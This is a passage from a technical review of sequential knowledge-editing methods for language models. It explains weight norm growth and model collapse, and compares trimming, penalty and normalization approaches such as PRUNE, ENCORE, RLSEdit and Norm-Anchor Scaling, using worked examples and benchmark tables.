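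Later edits tend to add more to the matrix than earlier ones. If every edit added the same amount, norm growth would be fairly harmless. The old value is the product of the matrix and the key, so it tends to get longer as the matrix grows. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* measured the values at several points during sequential editing and found that the average squared lengths of both old and new values rose roughly linearly with ‖W‖², with a steeper slope for the new values. The length of the keys hardly changed.

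If the slopes are s′ for new values and s for old ones, and K is the average of 1/‖k‖², each edit multiplies the squared norm by about

1 + K(s′ − s),

apart from a constant term. This factor is greater than 1, so growth is exponential. Larger weights lead to longer target values, and writing these makes the weights larger still. A likely reason is that the later layers respond mostly to the direction of the hidden state, so an edit has to add a longer vector to turn a longer hidden state towards a new answer.

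In the table's middle columns, each edit increases the squared norm by 0.2% of its current size, while in the last column each edit adds 0.2% of the original squared norm.

| Edits | Squared norm with feedback | Norm with feedback | Norm without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 500 | 2.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 2,000 | 54 | 7.4 | 2.2 |
| 3,000 | 401 | 20 | 2.6 |

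With feedback, 1,000 edits multiply the squared norm by about seven. This is hard to detect in the first few hundred edits, when growth looks much the same with or without feedback. Limiting each update to a fixed percentage of the current weights wouldn't prevent exponential growth, since the limit would rise along with the weights.

The measurements fit this account. When the researchers edited Llama-3 and GPT-J with MEMIT, the logarithm of the norm rose almost linearly with the number of edits. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves that growth is at most linear for editors that ignore earlier edits, but only if the residuals' length has a fixed limit, and the paper acknowledges that this limit can rise with the weights. The straight-line relationships are also empirical, so they may not hold far outside the measured range.

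### Does growth cause collapse?

Most of the evidence shows that norm growth and damage occur together. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* found that editing success fell as the norm rose. *BetaEdit* found that large total drift accompanied a loss of general ability on MMLU. Within a single run, such a correlation is weak evidence that norm growth causes the damage, because anything that increases steadily with the number of edits will correlate with anything that steadily gets worse.

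The timing of a collapse is more informative. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* applied 10,000 edits one at a time, with methods that included a version of MEMIT that accounts for earlier edits. The norm rose steeply at around 6,000 edits, just as the model's sentiment classification and editing scores dropped. The growth in the norm could have caused the collapse, but the collapse could also have caused the growth, because a model that is already failing may need much longer target values.

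Growth in weight norms is not always harmful. Gupta, Fang and colleagues found that norms also rise when developers fine-tune all of Llama-2-7B on programming questions or train it further on 20 billion tokens of Python code. They suggest that this does no harm because all the matrices grow together. Editing, by contrast, enlarges only a few.

The norm of an edited matrix can grow moderately without performance collapsing. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* also tested a sequential method designed to give the same result as editing all the facts in one batch. In Qwen3-8B, the norm of the edited matrix in layer 4 rose 25%, from 170 after 1,000 edits to 212 after 10,000. Over those edits, efficacy fell only from 98.8% to 91.3%, and the MMLU score from 72.5% to 70.5%.

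An experiment that varied the order of edits comes closer to testing the cause. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* ranked 4,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B by the size of what MEMIT would write for each in the original model. It then applied them in three different orders: the usual order, smallest first, and largest first. Each score below is the harmonic mean of the efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores.

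| Method | Number of edits | Usual order | Smallest first | Largest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 300 | 85.9 | 84.9 | 51.5 |
| AlphaEdit | 1,500 | 81.8 | 82.8 | 54.7 |

Collapse came much sooner when the largest edits were made first. These edits may also be the hardest to write, which could lower the scores for reasons other than size. But when the researchers rescaled every new value to a standard length, the order of the edits changed the scores by less than three points at these stages. This suggests that the size of the value an edit writes matters more than the edit's difficulty.

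Rescaling also delayed collapse, from 400 edits to 1,500 with MEMIT and from 4,000 to more than 20,000 with AlphaEdit. This is good evidence that writing long values contributes to collapse, but weaker evidence that the norm of the matrix is responsible, because shorter values usually also mean shorter residuals, which interfere less with earlier edits.

Penalizing the change in weights has had mixed results. Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues found that a penalty helped MEMIT considerably, but with EMMET, the batch version of ROME, it lowered the editing scores and did not noticeably improve general abilities. If norm growth were the main cause of damage in every method, a penalty should help EMMET too, unless any penalty strong enough to slow the growth also kept the facts from being written properly.

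*Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) instead attributes collapse to the gradual distortion of the matrix's dominant singular directions, the input and output directions in which it acts most strongly. This distortion can occur with or without a change in the norm.

*Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the norm of the edited matrix constant by multiplying the matrix by an orthogonal one, which rotates or reflects its outputs without changing their length. The method retained 95.73% of the models' general abilities and improved sequential editing performance by 12.08% over existing methods. Editing evidently doesn't require the norm to grow, but the models lost some general ability even with a constant norm. A more direct test of the norm's effect would be to multiply one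 matrix of an unedited model by a constant greater than one, which would increase its norm without writing any facts or changing its singular directions.

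## Trimming each update after it has been computed

If large weight changes help cause collapse, one simple remedy is to make each update smaller before adding it to the model. RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit do this by removing or shrinking part of the update computed by an existing editor, such as ROME or MEMIT. They differ in which part they treat as harmful. RECT and AdaEdit remove small parts of the update, while PRUNE shrinks large ones.

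### What each method removes

RECT, which Gu, Xu and colleagues introduced in 2024, ranks the entries of an update by their size relative to the weights they would change, |Δᵢⱼ|/|Wᵢⱼ|. It keeps a chosen share of the entries, those with the highest ratios, and sets the rest to zero.

PRUNE and AdaEdit instead split the update into components. Each component responds to one direction of input, produces one direction of output and has a strength, its singular value. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing*, designed PRUNE to work on the sum of all updates so far. It compares the singular values of that sum with σ_max, the largest singular value of the original matrix. Any singular value σ above σ_max is replaced by

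σ_max + log_α(σ/σ_max),

where α sets the strength of the restraint. Smaller values stay as they are. If σ_max is 10 and α is e, a singular value of 935 shrinks to 14.5.

*AdaEdit* (Li and Chu, 2025) keeps only the components of each update with the largest singular values. It then sets all but the largest entries in each remaining component's input and output vectors to zero, and rescales each vector to its original length. For example, the vector (0.8, 0.6) becomes (0.8, 0) and then (1, 0).

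Suppose the original matrix has rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), so its singular values are 4 and 2. An update with rows (5, 3) and (3, 5) writes two facts, one with key (1, 0) and residual (5, 3), and the other with key (0, 1) and residual (3, 5). In the table, RECT keeps half the entries, PRUNE uses α = 2, and AdaEdit keeps one component without thinning it.

| Method | Trimmed update | Frobenius norm | Singular values | Share of each residual written |
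|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 3), (3, 5) | 8.25 | 8 and 2 | 100% |
| RECT | (0, 3), (3, 0) | 4.24 | 3 and 3 | 26% |
| PRUNE | (3.5, 1.5), (1.5, 3.5) | 5.39 | 5 and 2 | 65% |
| AdaEdit | (4, 4), (4, 4) | 8.00 | 8 and 0 | 94% |

RECT ranks entries by relative change, which favours changes to weights near zero. Here it deletes the two largest entries because the weights they change are also large. AdaEdit reduces the norm by only 3%, but the small component it discards contains the whole difference between the two facts, so the trimmed update shifts the values for both by the same amount, (4, 4). PRUNE preserves that difference and shrinks what the facts have in common.

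### The case against large components

Ma and colleagues based PRUNE on the condition number, a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest. It measures how unevenly the matrix stretches different inputs. They edited LLaMA-2-7B with ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and found that the condition number of the edited matrix rose steeply, usually as the model's general abilities declined. The largest singular value grew while the smallest hardly changed.

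Their theoretical argument asks how far a key would have to move for the edited matrix to retrieve the same value as before. In the simplest case, an invertible matrix W with Wk = v, the new key k̃ satisfies (W + Δ)k̃ = v. Subtracting one equation from the other gives W(k − k̃) = Δk̃, and therefore

‖k − k̃‖/‖k̃‖ ≤ κ‖Δ‖/‖W‖,

where κ is the condition number and the matrix norms are spectral norms. With a high condition number, even a relatively small update could therefore require a large shift in the key. The full theorem extends this to matrices that aren't square.

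The argument is weaker than it looks, because the rise in the condition number doesn't loosen the bound for an update of a given size. Since κ is ‖W‖ divided by the smallest singular value, ‖W‖ cancels and the bound is ‖Δ‖ divided by the smallest singular value, which hardly changed in Ma and colleagues' own measurements. The keys for old facts also don't move to compensate for an edit. The earlier layers supply much the same key as before, and the retrieved value shifts by Δk, which doesn't depend on the condition number. The rising condition number may simply be a sign that the accumulated updates have become very large.

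Ma and colleagues also argue that large singular values contain redundant information. Their extreme example is an editor that writes the same fact N times, which makes the largest singular value N times as large. But editors compute each update from the current weights, so the residual for a second edit of the same fact would be close to zero. Redundancy is more plausible among different facts with similar residuals.

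### The case against small components

Li and Chu, by contrast, consider most of an update redundant and think the redundant part interferes with other edits. In a test of 500 MEMIT edits to Llama-2-7B, discarding small components and thinning the rest preserved performance better than dropping entries at random or keeping only the largest entries.

An update that writes a single fact has only one nonzero singular value, so it has no small components to discard. Li and Chu wrote facts one at a time in their main experiment, so any benefit from trimming there must have come from thinning the vectors. AdaEdit also computes its target values differently, using only the outputs of the feed-forward blocks, which may account for some of its results.

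### The original experiments

Gu and colleagues reported that RECT substantially reduced the damage to general abilities while keeping over 94% of editing performance.

Ma and colleagues tested PRUNE with the same three editors on GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-2-7B and LLaMA-3-8B, applying up to a few hundred edits one at a time. They measured general ability on mathematical reasoning, summarization, question answering and natural language inference. After 100 MEMIT edits to LLaMA-2-7B on zsRE, scores on these tasks fell almost to zero without PRUNE, but with it they stayed close to the unedited model's. PRUNE helped MEND much less, keeping it usable for about 20 edits instead of 10.

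The table shows results for ROME on LLaMA-2-7B with ConceptEdit, a dataset of edits to the definitions of concepts.

| Edits | Efficacy, ROME | Efficacy, ROME with PRUNE | Reasoning, ROME | Reasoning, ROME with PRUNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 55.4% | 56.5% | 20.7% | 85.2% |
| 100 | 28.3% | 46.2% | 12.3% | 90.8% |
| 200 | 10.1% | 35.8% | 0% | 72.9% |

PRUNE protected reasoning very well and didn't lower efficacy compared with ROME alone. But after 200 edits, almost two thirds of the new definitions had still failed.

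In these experiments, Ma and colleagues applied PRUNE only once, after the last edit. Applying it several times during the sequence worked better. After 500 ROME edits to GPT-2 XL on CounterFact, efficacy was 84.6% with repeated trimming and 56.8% with a single application. Repeated trimming probably helps because later edits start from less distorted weights.

Li and Chu ran a longer test, with 3,000 single edits to Llama-3-8B.

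| Method | Efficacy, CounterFact | Paraphrase score, CounterFact | Neighbourhood score, CounterFact | Efficacy, zsRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 27.5% | 13.7% | 14.1% | 21.2% |
| PRUNE | 52.8% | 23.3% | 29.9% | 0.0% |
| RECT | 76.7% | 42.6% | 42.8% | 63.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.2% | 90.9% | 68.5% | 92.3% |
| AdaEdit | 97.3% | 91.2% | 68.2% | 92.3% |

RECT did better than PRUNE, but this is weak evidence for removing the small parts of an update, because Li and Chu wrote their own version of PRUNE from its published description. AdaEdit scored far higher than both, but no higher than AlphaEdit, which doesn't trim its updates.

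After 5,000 edits, AdaEdit scored 66.2% on MMLU, compared with 65.2% for AlphaEdit and 69.3% for the unedited model. MEMIT and PRUNE scored zero. On school mathematics, AdaEdit scored 54.5%, while AlphaEdit scored 51.6% in one of the paper's tables and 48.6% in another. Because the two AlphaEdit figures differ by three percentage points, AdaEdit's small lead over AlphaEdit may not be real.

### Results on long sequences

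Trimming did much worse in later tests. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* applied all 20,877 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time. Efficacy ended at 49.9% with both RECT and PRUNE, and at 51.0% with MEMIT. This score compares the probabilities of the old and new answers, so random choice would give 50%. On zsRE, where the new answer has to be the model's top choice, RECT and PRUNE scored zero and MEMIT about 1%.

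The CounterFact scores also suggest that the model's answers no longer depended on the prompts. For each of the three methods, efficacy and the neighbourhood score add up to almost exactly 100%. This would happen if the model preferred the same one of the two answers for both the edited subject and its neighbours.

The damage came early in the sequence. The researchers counted a model as collapsed at the first checkpoint where the harmonic mean of its efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores was 60 or less. In Llama-3-8B, MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE all collapsed at 400 edits. In GPT-J, RECT delayed collapse to 2,800 edits, compared with 1,600 for MEMIT and PRUNE. By the same standard, Li and Chu's RECT and PRUNE models had also collapsed by 3,000 edits, with harmonic means of about 50 and 31.

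Two smaller datasets gave similar results in Llama-3-8B. After 1,266 edits about recent events, MEMIT, RECT and PRUNE all had an efficacy of zero, while AlphaEdit's was 95.1%. After 306 edits to biographical facts, the same three methods again scored zero, while AlphaEdit scored 62.1%.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* tested whether trimming could prevent collapse in a different editor, a version of AlphaEdit that ignores earlier edits. It tried RECT, PRUNE, AdaEdit's trimming and SPHERE, which removes changes along the original matrix's main directions. It varied the strength of the trimming from none to complete removal of the update. All four delayed collapse, but only by a few hundred edits, while editors that took earlier edits into account lasted for thousands. This makes it more likely that AdaEdit's good results at 3,000 edits came mainly from how it computes its updates.

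PRUNE is also slow because it has to compute the singular values of large matrices. On one GPU, 10,000 single edits to LLaMA-3-8B took 28 hours with PRUNE and 16 hours with either MEMIT or RECT.

### Why limiting each update doesn't limit the total

Total drift depends on the number, size and direction of the updates, so halving the size of every update only delays the drift. Drift then reaches a given size after twice as many edits if the updates all point the same way, and after four times as many if they are mutually perpendicular.

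In practice, the delay can be shorter because updates tend to get larger during a sequence. In Ma and colleagues' MEMIT run on LLaMA-2-7B, the largest singular value of the accumulated updates was 7.5 after 10 edits, 23 after 100 and 935 after 200. Removing 90% of the total at 200 edits would leave about 94, four times the untrimmed total at 100. Trimming from the start would slow this growth but wouldn't remove the feedback between weights and target values that drives it. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* objects to limits on individual updates for this reason, since they constrain the step but not the length of the target value.

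*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* proves that trimmed updates have the same upper bound on weight growth as the editor's untrimmed updates, so trimming doesn't improve the worst case. The proof assumes that trimming never increases an update's norm. AdaEdit doesn't strictly guarantee this, because its thinned vectors may overlap and add up to a larger change.

PRUNE is a partial exception because it trims the accumulated change. If an editor applies it after every edit, no singular value of that change can rise far above σ_max. But the change can still be large if it is spread over many directions. The edited matrix in LLaMA-3-8B has 4,096 singular values, and if the accumulated change reached σ_max in all 4,096 directions, which PRUNE allows, its Frobenius norm would be 64 times σ_max.

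### Why stronger trimming loses the edit

Trimming an update reduces both the damage it does and how much of the intended change it writes. For a single fact, ROME's update is guaranteed to cause the smallest expected disturbance, and the guarantee still holds when the update is scaled down to write only part of the residual. Removing selected entries or components therefore can't do better, by this measure, than scaling down the whole update.

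In the earlier example with C = diag(9, 1), ROME's update was (0.1, 0.9), with an expected disturbance of 0.9. Setting the smaller entry to zero leaves (0, 0.9), which writes 90% of the residual with a disturbance of 0.81. Multiplying the whole update by 0.9 gives (0.09, 0.81), which also writes 90% of the residual but with a disturbance of 0.73. With enough trimming, the update writes too little of the residual for the model to switch to the new answer.

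Selective trimming could still reduce other kinds of damage, such as interference with earlier edits. To do so reliably, it would have to remove the parts of an update that shift the values for those edits' keys. RECT, PRUNE and AdaEdit select entries and components by size, without using these keys. But a small component that lines up with an earlier fact's key can do more damage to that fact than a large one that doesn't.

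## Penalising total drift and fixing the scale of what is written

Trimming discards part of an update that is already too large, whereas the methods below act earlier. Some penalise the weight change in the problem the editor solves, which makes the solution smaller. Others control the length of the vector the editor tries to write. These methods have lasted far longer than trimming, though the number of times the weights were changed varies greatly between tests.

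### A penalty inside MEMIT's objective

Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues added a third term to MEMIT's objective, and this term is the core of their method, ENCORE. With K₁ for the new facts' keys, R for their residuals and C for the second-moment matrix of ordinary keys, the editor minimizes

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ E‖Δx‖² + ν‖Δ‖²,

where ν sets the strength of the new penalty. Setting the derivative to zero gives

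Δ = RK₁ᵀ(λC + K₁K₁ᵀ + νI)⁻¹.

This is MEMIT's formula with ν added to every diagonal entry of the matrix it inverts. ENCORE has a Frobenius penalty and MEMIT does not, although some descriptions of MEMIT wrongly include one.

For Llama3-8B, ENCORE uses λ = 15,000 and ν = 20. The effect of the ν penalty depends on the direction of the update. Where ordinary keys have a mean square of 0.1, λC contributes 1,500, so adding 20 changes almost nothing. Where their mean square is 0.0001, λC contributes only 1.5, and adding 20 shrinks the update in that direction to about a fourteenth of its size without the penalty. MEMIT makes large changes in directions that ordinary text rarely uses, because its objective barely penalises them, and ENCORE limits those changes. This may matter most in long sequences of edits, since every edit favours the same rare directions and the changes can accumulate.

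### Stopping the search for the target value

ENCORE's second part concerns the gradient descent that finds the target value. The researchers compared the probabilities of 1,000 edited facts with those of facts the model had learned in training. The facts learned in training had an average probability of 0.49 in unedited Llama3-8B. The edited facts averaged 0.99 with EMMET (the batch version of ROME), 0.77 with MEMIT and 0.75 with AlphaEdit. The researchers call this overfitting and suspect that it contributes to the loss of general ability.

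ENCORE continues the descent until the new answer is the most probable one after every random opening, then takes one to four more steps, depending on the model and dataset. The descent begins at the current value, so fewer steps usually mean a shorter residual and a smaller update. Stopping early also saves time. With MEMIT, an edit to Llama3-8B took 3.3 seconds instead of 8.7.

Early stopping can make edits too weak. In GPT2-XL, it lowered the average probability of MEMIT's edits to 0.14, well below the 0.39 for facts the model already knew. After 10,000 edits, the paraphrase score was 73.7% with early stopping and 79.9% without it.

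### Results after 10,000 edits

The main test applied 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores before it. The last column measures the variety of word sequences in generated text, and a low value means the model repeats itself.

| Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score | Overall | Variety of text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
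| MEMIT | 49.7% | 49.3% | 51.3% | 50.1 | 373 |
| MEMIT with early stopping | 65.8% | 57.6% | 50.3% | 57.2 | 561 |
| MEMIT with the penalty | 85.7% | 77.1% | 58.5% | 71.9 | 367 |
| ENCORE (both) | 88.8% | 78.2% | 60.1% | 73.7 | 524 |

By making the weight change smaller, the penalty accounts for most of the gain in editing scores. MEMIT's scores are at chance level. But the penalty alone left the model's text as repetitive as MEMIT did, and only early stopping made it less repetitive.

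The gains were much smaller where MEMIT had not collapsed. With both parts, the overall score rose from 67.9 to 76.0 in Llama-2-7B, but only from 74.2 to 74.6 in GPT2-XL. On zsRE, adding the penalty lowered MEMIT's efficacy in Llama3-8B from 96.5% to 90.4%. In these results, a penalty on weight change seems to help a great deal when a run would otherwise fail, but it can modestly reduce performance when the run would have succeeded anyway.

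Gupta and colleagues report that ENCORE preserved the original model's general abilities throughout. They tested six tasks with 100 questions each, so the average has a sampling error of about two points, and they could have missed a small decline. ENCORE also slowed the growth of the edited matrices and kept each layer's share of the hidden state close to its original value.

### Why some editors gain little from the penalty

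The penalty helped EMMET and AlphaEdit much less. In Llama-2-7B, EMMET scored 76.3 overall without it. The best setting for editing, ν = 20, lowered the score to 74.1 and made general ability worse. The best setting for general ability, ν = 100, lowered the score to 72.6 and left general ability about the same.

The appendix that reports this doesn't give a theoretical reason, but it does describe a trade-off. A very strong penalty would protect the model completely but prevent editing, while a weak one lets the norm grow. The appendix adds that AlphaEdit already has a norm penalty, which fails to stop the growth.

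The formulas suggest an explanation for EMMET. A penalty can reduce how much of the residual MEMIT writes, but EMMET has to write all of it, so the penalty can only turn its update towards the minimum-norm one. Take the earlier example with C = diag(9, 1), key (1, 1) and residual 1. Adding 1 to each diagonal entry changes EMMET's exact update from (0.1, 0.9) to (0.17, 0.83). The update's norm falls by 6%, but the expected disturbance to ordinary text rises from 0.90 to 0.94. For MEMIT with λ = 1, the same penalty cuts the share of the residual written from 53% to 38% and the disturbance from 0.25 to 0.13.

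### One step or the whole distance

Gupta and colleagues write their penalty as ‖W − W₀‖² and describe W₀ as the original matrix, which would make it a penalty on total drift. But the objective contains only the current batch's facts, so if W₀ stays the original matrix, the best solution for the second batch is the original model plus the second batch's edits, and the first batch's edits are lost. The formula makes sense for sequential editing only if W₀ means the weights just before each batch. The penalty then starts from zero at every batch, so it limits the size of each step, but total drift can keep growing.

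The main test would hardly show this, because it makes its 10,000 edits in batches of 100 and so changes the weights only 100 times. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* tested ENCORE one fact at a time on WikiBigEdit, a long stream of questions built from real changes to the Wikidata database. ENCORE collapsed at around 25,000 edits. After 32,541 edits, its average score across edit success, rewordings and unrelated questions was 3.8%.

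### A penalty on total drift that keeps the earlier edits

Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Hard Writes and Rigid Preservation*, penalize the whole distance without erasing earlier edits. Their method, RLSEdit, keeps every batch in the objective. After t batches, it looks for the matrix W that minimizes

Σᵢ ‖WKᵢ − Vᵢ‖² + α‖W − W₀‖² + β‖(W − W₀)K₀‖²,

where Kᵢ and Vᵢ hold the keys and target values of batch i, and K₀ holds the preserved keys. The second term penalizes total drift. The third penalizes the change in outputs for ordinary text. All three are soft, so the solution can miss a target slightly if hitting it would cost too much elsewhere.

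The solution turns out to need only a small correction at each batch. Let

S = αI + βK₀K₀ᵀ + Σᵢ KᵢKᵢᵀ,

with the sum running over all batches including the new one. If R is the new batch's residual under the present weights, the update is

Δ = RKₜᵀS⁻¹.

This has the same form as ENCORE's formula, except that S also contains the keys of all earlier edits. No separate term pulls the weights back towards W₀, because the current matrix already minimizes the previous objective, so the pull of the old facts and the pull of the original weights cancel there. RLSEdit stores the inverse of S and corrects it after each batch, so the computation per batch doesn't depend on how many batches came before. In tests with 10,000 edits, its updates took 56% to 73% as long as AlphaEdit's.

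The paper proves a bound on how far the weights can drift under this objective, and that bound can grow in proportion to the number of edits. A simpler argument gives a bound that grows more slowly. The solution can't score worse than the unedited model, which has no drift or disturbance and is penalised only for missing every target. So α times the squared drift is at most the sum of the squared residuals measured on the original weights. If each of n residuals has length r, drift is at most r√(n/α). This limit still rises with the number of edits, because α stays fixed while the number of facts to fit grows. Keeping the limit constant would require raising α as edits accumulate, and more edits would then fail.

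On 10,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B in batches of 100, RLSEdit had an efficacy of 89.9%, a paraphrase score of 72.8% and a neighbourhood score of 60.6%. AlphaEdit scored 66.8%, 58.3% and 51.8%. The RLSEdit paper doesn't compare the method with ENCORE, but the two sets of experiments had the same number of edits and batch size, and MEMIT's efficacy was 49.7% in both. RLSEdit's harmonic mean works out at 72.5, slightly below ENCORE's 73.7. Taking every earlier edit into account gave no visible advantage after 100 weight changes, though it might after thousands. The zsRE results are harder to compare because MEMIT's efficacy in Llama-3-8B was 1.0% in Wang and colleagues' experiments and 96.5% in Gupta and colleagues', a gap so large that it must come from the set-up.

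Older edits also faded. After all 10,000 edits, efficacy was 81.3% on the first 4,000 and 71.2% on the first 500. The objective protects each old value only for the key recorded when the edit was made. If other weight changes alter the subject's key or the way later layers read the value, the model can lose the fact even though the edited matrix still stores it.

Wang and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether distance from the original weights matters in itself. They removed the drift penalty (α = 0) but kept the penalty on changed outputs. In Llama-3-8B, efficacy fell from 89.9% to 87.0%, and the other scores fell slightly. Qwen2.5-7B did best without the drift penalty. Removing the output penalty instead could make the equations numerically unstable in long runs. So once an editing method accounts for earlier edits and protects ordinary outputs, penalising weight distance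 adds about three points of efficacy in Llama-3-8B and has no benefit in Qwen2.5-7B.

### Fixing the length of the target value

A penalty on the weights leaves the target value alone, and target values get longer as the edited matrix grows. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* breaks this feedback with a method called Norm-Anchor Scaling. Before the sequence begins, the editor makes 1,000 trial edits on the unedited model and computes the root-mean-square length of their target values, τ. It is about 5.3 in Llama3-8B and 63 in GPT-J. During the sequence, the editor finds each target value v̂ in the usual way and replaces it with

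v′ = τ v̂/‖v̂‖.

The direction stays the same and the length is always τ. The change takes one line of code, and its effect on running time was too small to measure reliably.

To see why this restrains the weights, recall that a minimum-norm edit changes the squared norm of the matrix by (‖v′‖² − ‖v‖²)/‖k‖², where v is the old value. Suppose the key has length 2 and τ is 5. An old value shorter than 5 still makes the norm grow, but an old value of length 7 makes the squared norm fall by 6. Large weights produce long old values, so the matrix stops growing once old values are about as long as τ. The paper found that the average squared length of old values was close to a straight line in the squared norm, s‖W‖² + b. The squared norm then settles at

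‖W‖² = (τ² − b)/s.

This ceiling depends on a fitted line, which may not hold outside the measured range. A weaker bound doesn't depend on the fit. Each edit can add at most τ²/‖k‖² to the squared norm, so if the keys have similar lengths, the norm can't grow faster than the square root of the number of edits, which rules out exponential growth. The same argument applies to ROME's update if one weights the norm by ordinary keys.

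Neither result guarantees that the matrix stays near its original values, since it can drift far from them while its norm stays constant. Norm-Anchor Scaling limits total drift only loosely, as a side effect.

Shortening target values might weaken the edits, so the researchers tested rescaling on 1,000 separate edits to fresh copies of Llama-3-8B. MEMIT's efficacy was 98.2% with and without rescaling, and AlphaEdit's rose from 98.0% to 99.0%. Among the quarter of edits that rescaling shortened most, MEMIT's paraphrase score fell from 90.8% to 88.0%, and AlphaEdit's stayed at 88.4%. The exact length matters little. When the researchers deliberately estimated τ from unusually short or long target values, between 4.6 and 6.0, the overall score after 4,000 edits stayed between 83.0 and 83.9.

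In Llama-3-8B, rescaling delayed MEMIT's collapse from 400 single edits to 1,500. AlphaEdit, which also steers each update away from ordinary keys and earlier edits, failed at 4,000 edits without rescaling. With rescaling, it got through the whole dataset of about 21,000 edits without collapsing, lasting at least 14 times as long as rescaled MEMIT. In GPT-J, rescaling delayed MEMIT's collapse from 1,600 edits to 3,200. Long target values speed up a collapse, but they can't be the only cause, because MEMIT still collapsed when rescaling fixed their length and stopped the runaway growth.

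The table gives the scores after all 20,877 CounterFact edits, written one at a time.

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase score | Neighbourhood score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | unedited | 7.2% | 9.4% | 89.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 66.3% | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit, rescaled | 98.0% | 82.7% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | unedited | 12.6% | 15.3% | 86.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit | 84.6% | 58.4% | 69.0% |
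| Qwen2.5-7B | AlphaEdit, rescaled | 90.4% | 55.1% | 73.2% |
| GPT-J | unedited | 15.1% | 17.6% | 83.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 62.7% | 54.6% | 54.7% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit, rescaled | 98.7% | 90.7% | 60.8% |

Efficacy in Llama-3-8B is almost as high as for a single edit, but the neighbourhood score falls sharply. With rescaling, it was 86.6% after one edit, 64.6% after 10,000 and 60.4% after 20,877, compared with 89.8% in the unedited model. Since chance level on this measure is 50%, the model had kept only about a quarter of its original margin above chance by the end. The paper describes the run as free of clear degradation, which is fair for the edits and for most of the language tasks it tracked, but not for nearby facts.

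Norm-Anchor Scaling also helped editors that already had their own controls. In the WikiBigEdit run, ENCORE ended at 3.8% without rescaling and 63.5% with it. LyapLock, which limits the cumulative disturbance to old knowledge, rose from 49.0% to 60.5%. On the multi-step questions of MQuAKE, AlphaEdit's accuracy fell from 16.2% after 100 edits to almost zero after 3,000. With rescaling, it was 16.7% after 100 edits and 17.5% after 3,000.

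### Measuring each edit against the edits before it

Norm-Anchor Scaling takes its standard length from the unedited model, while some other editors update their standard during editing. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls the second approach lifelong normalization and found it in several editors that work well over long sequences of edits, including UltraEdit and RLEdit, both from 2025.

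These editors don't search for a target value. For each fact, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the edited matrix's output, which gives the direction in which the output should move. They keep a running mean and standard deviation of each entry over all edits so far, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. They do the same for the key. UltraEdit then computes the update from the normalized vectors. If H holds a batch's keys and V the shifts to write, which are the normalized gradients reversed and scaled, it minimizes

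‖ΔH − V‖² + λ‖Δ‖²,

and the solution is Δ = VHᵀ(HHᵀ + λI)⁻¹. RLEdit first passes the normalized vectors through a trained network. The second term is again a penalty on the size of one step, and nothing in the objective protects ordinary keys.

Dividing by the standard deviation fixes the scale of what the editor writes, because if gradients grow as the weights change, the divisor grows too. Subtracting the mean removes whatever all the edits have in common. Suppose any two gradients overlap only in a shared component that makes up a fifth of each one's squared length, so their cosine is 0.2. If the vectors computed from the keys have a cosine of 0.5, the updates have an average cosine of 0.1, and total drift after 1,000 edits is about ten times what it would be without the shared component.

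Ma, Chen and colleagues found that in GPT-J, the cosines between successive updates were close to zero with normalization and far from zero without it. They also prove that the expected size of each update stays bounded and that updates for unrelated facts become perpendicular on average. Bounded updates can still add up, so this doesn't limit total drift. The proof also assumes that the distribution of gradients changes less and less over the sequence. They support this assumption by showing that their running estimates settle down, but this is weak evidence, because a running average changes more slowly as its sample grows even when the thing it measures keeps moving.

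### Earlier edits that help later ones

Ma, Chen and colleagues applied the second half of a long sequence of edits either after the first half or directly to the unedited model. These edits worked better after the first half, although one would expect each edit to make the next one harder.

The likely reason is that an editor that starts in the middle has no running statistics, so it must estimate the mean and spread of thousands of entries from its first few batches. StableEdit, which builds on UltraEdit, therefore begins with a warm-up of 2,000 extra edits. It also replaces the separate standard deviations with a full covariance matrix, which accounts for correlations between entries. On WikiBigEdit, omitting the warm-up lowered efficacy in Mistral-7B from 78.9% to 77.0%. Warming up on medical facts instead of facts similar to those in the test changed scores by only 0.43 points on average.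 Since unrelated facts work nearly as well, earlier edits seem to help by setting the scale.

Even with this benefit, efficacy falls as edits accumulate. On WikiBigEdit in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, UltraEdit's efficacy fell from 79.6% after 17,000 edits to 69.0% after 500,000, and StableEdit's fell from 81.2% to 72.4%. These figures are still remarkably high for half a million edits, and on another dataset the researchers continued to two million without a collapse.

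The evidence that normalization is indispensable is less convincing. Without it, StableEdit's efficacy in Mistral-7B fell from 78.9% to 39.1%, but the unedited model also scores 39.1% on these questions, and the other scores are almost as close to the unedited model's. This suggests that the edits barely changed the model, rather than causing the "dramatic collapse" the paper describes. The raw gradients are tiny, and the measured variances imply that normalization enlarges them at least a hundredfold, so removing it without raising the learning rate leaves almost nothing to write. The experiment shows that updates need a suitable scale, but testing whether they need running statistics would require comparing normalization with a well-chosen constant scaling factor.

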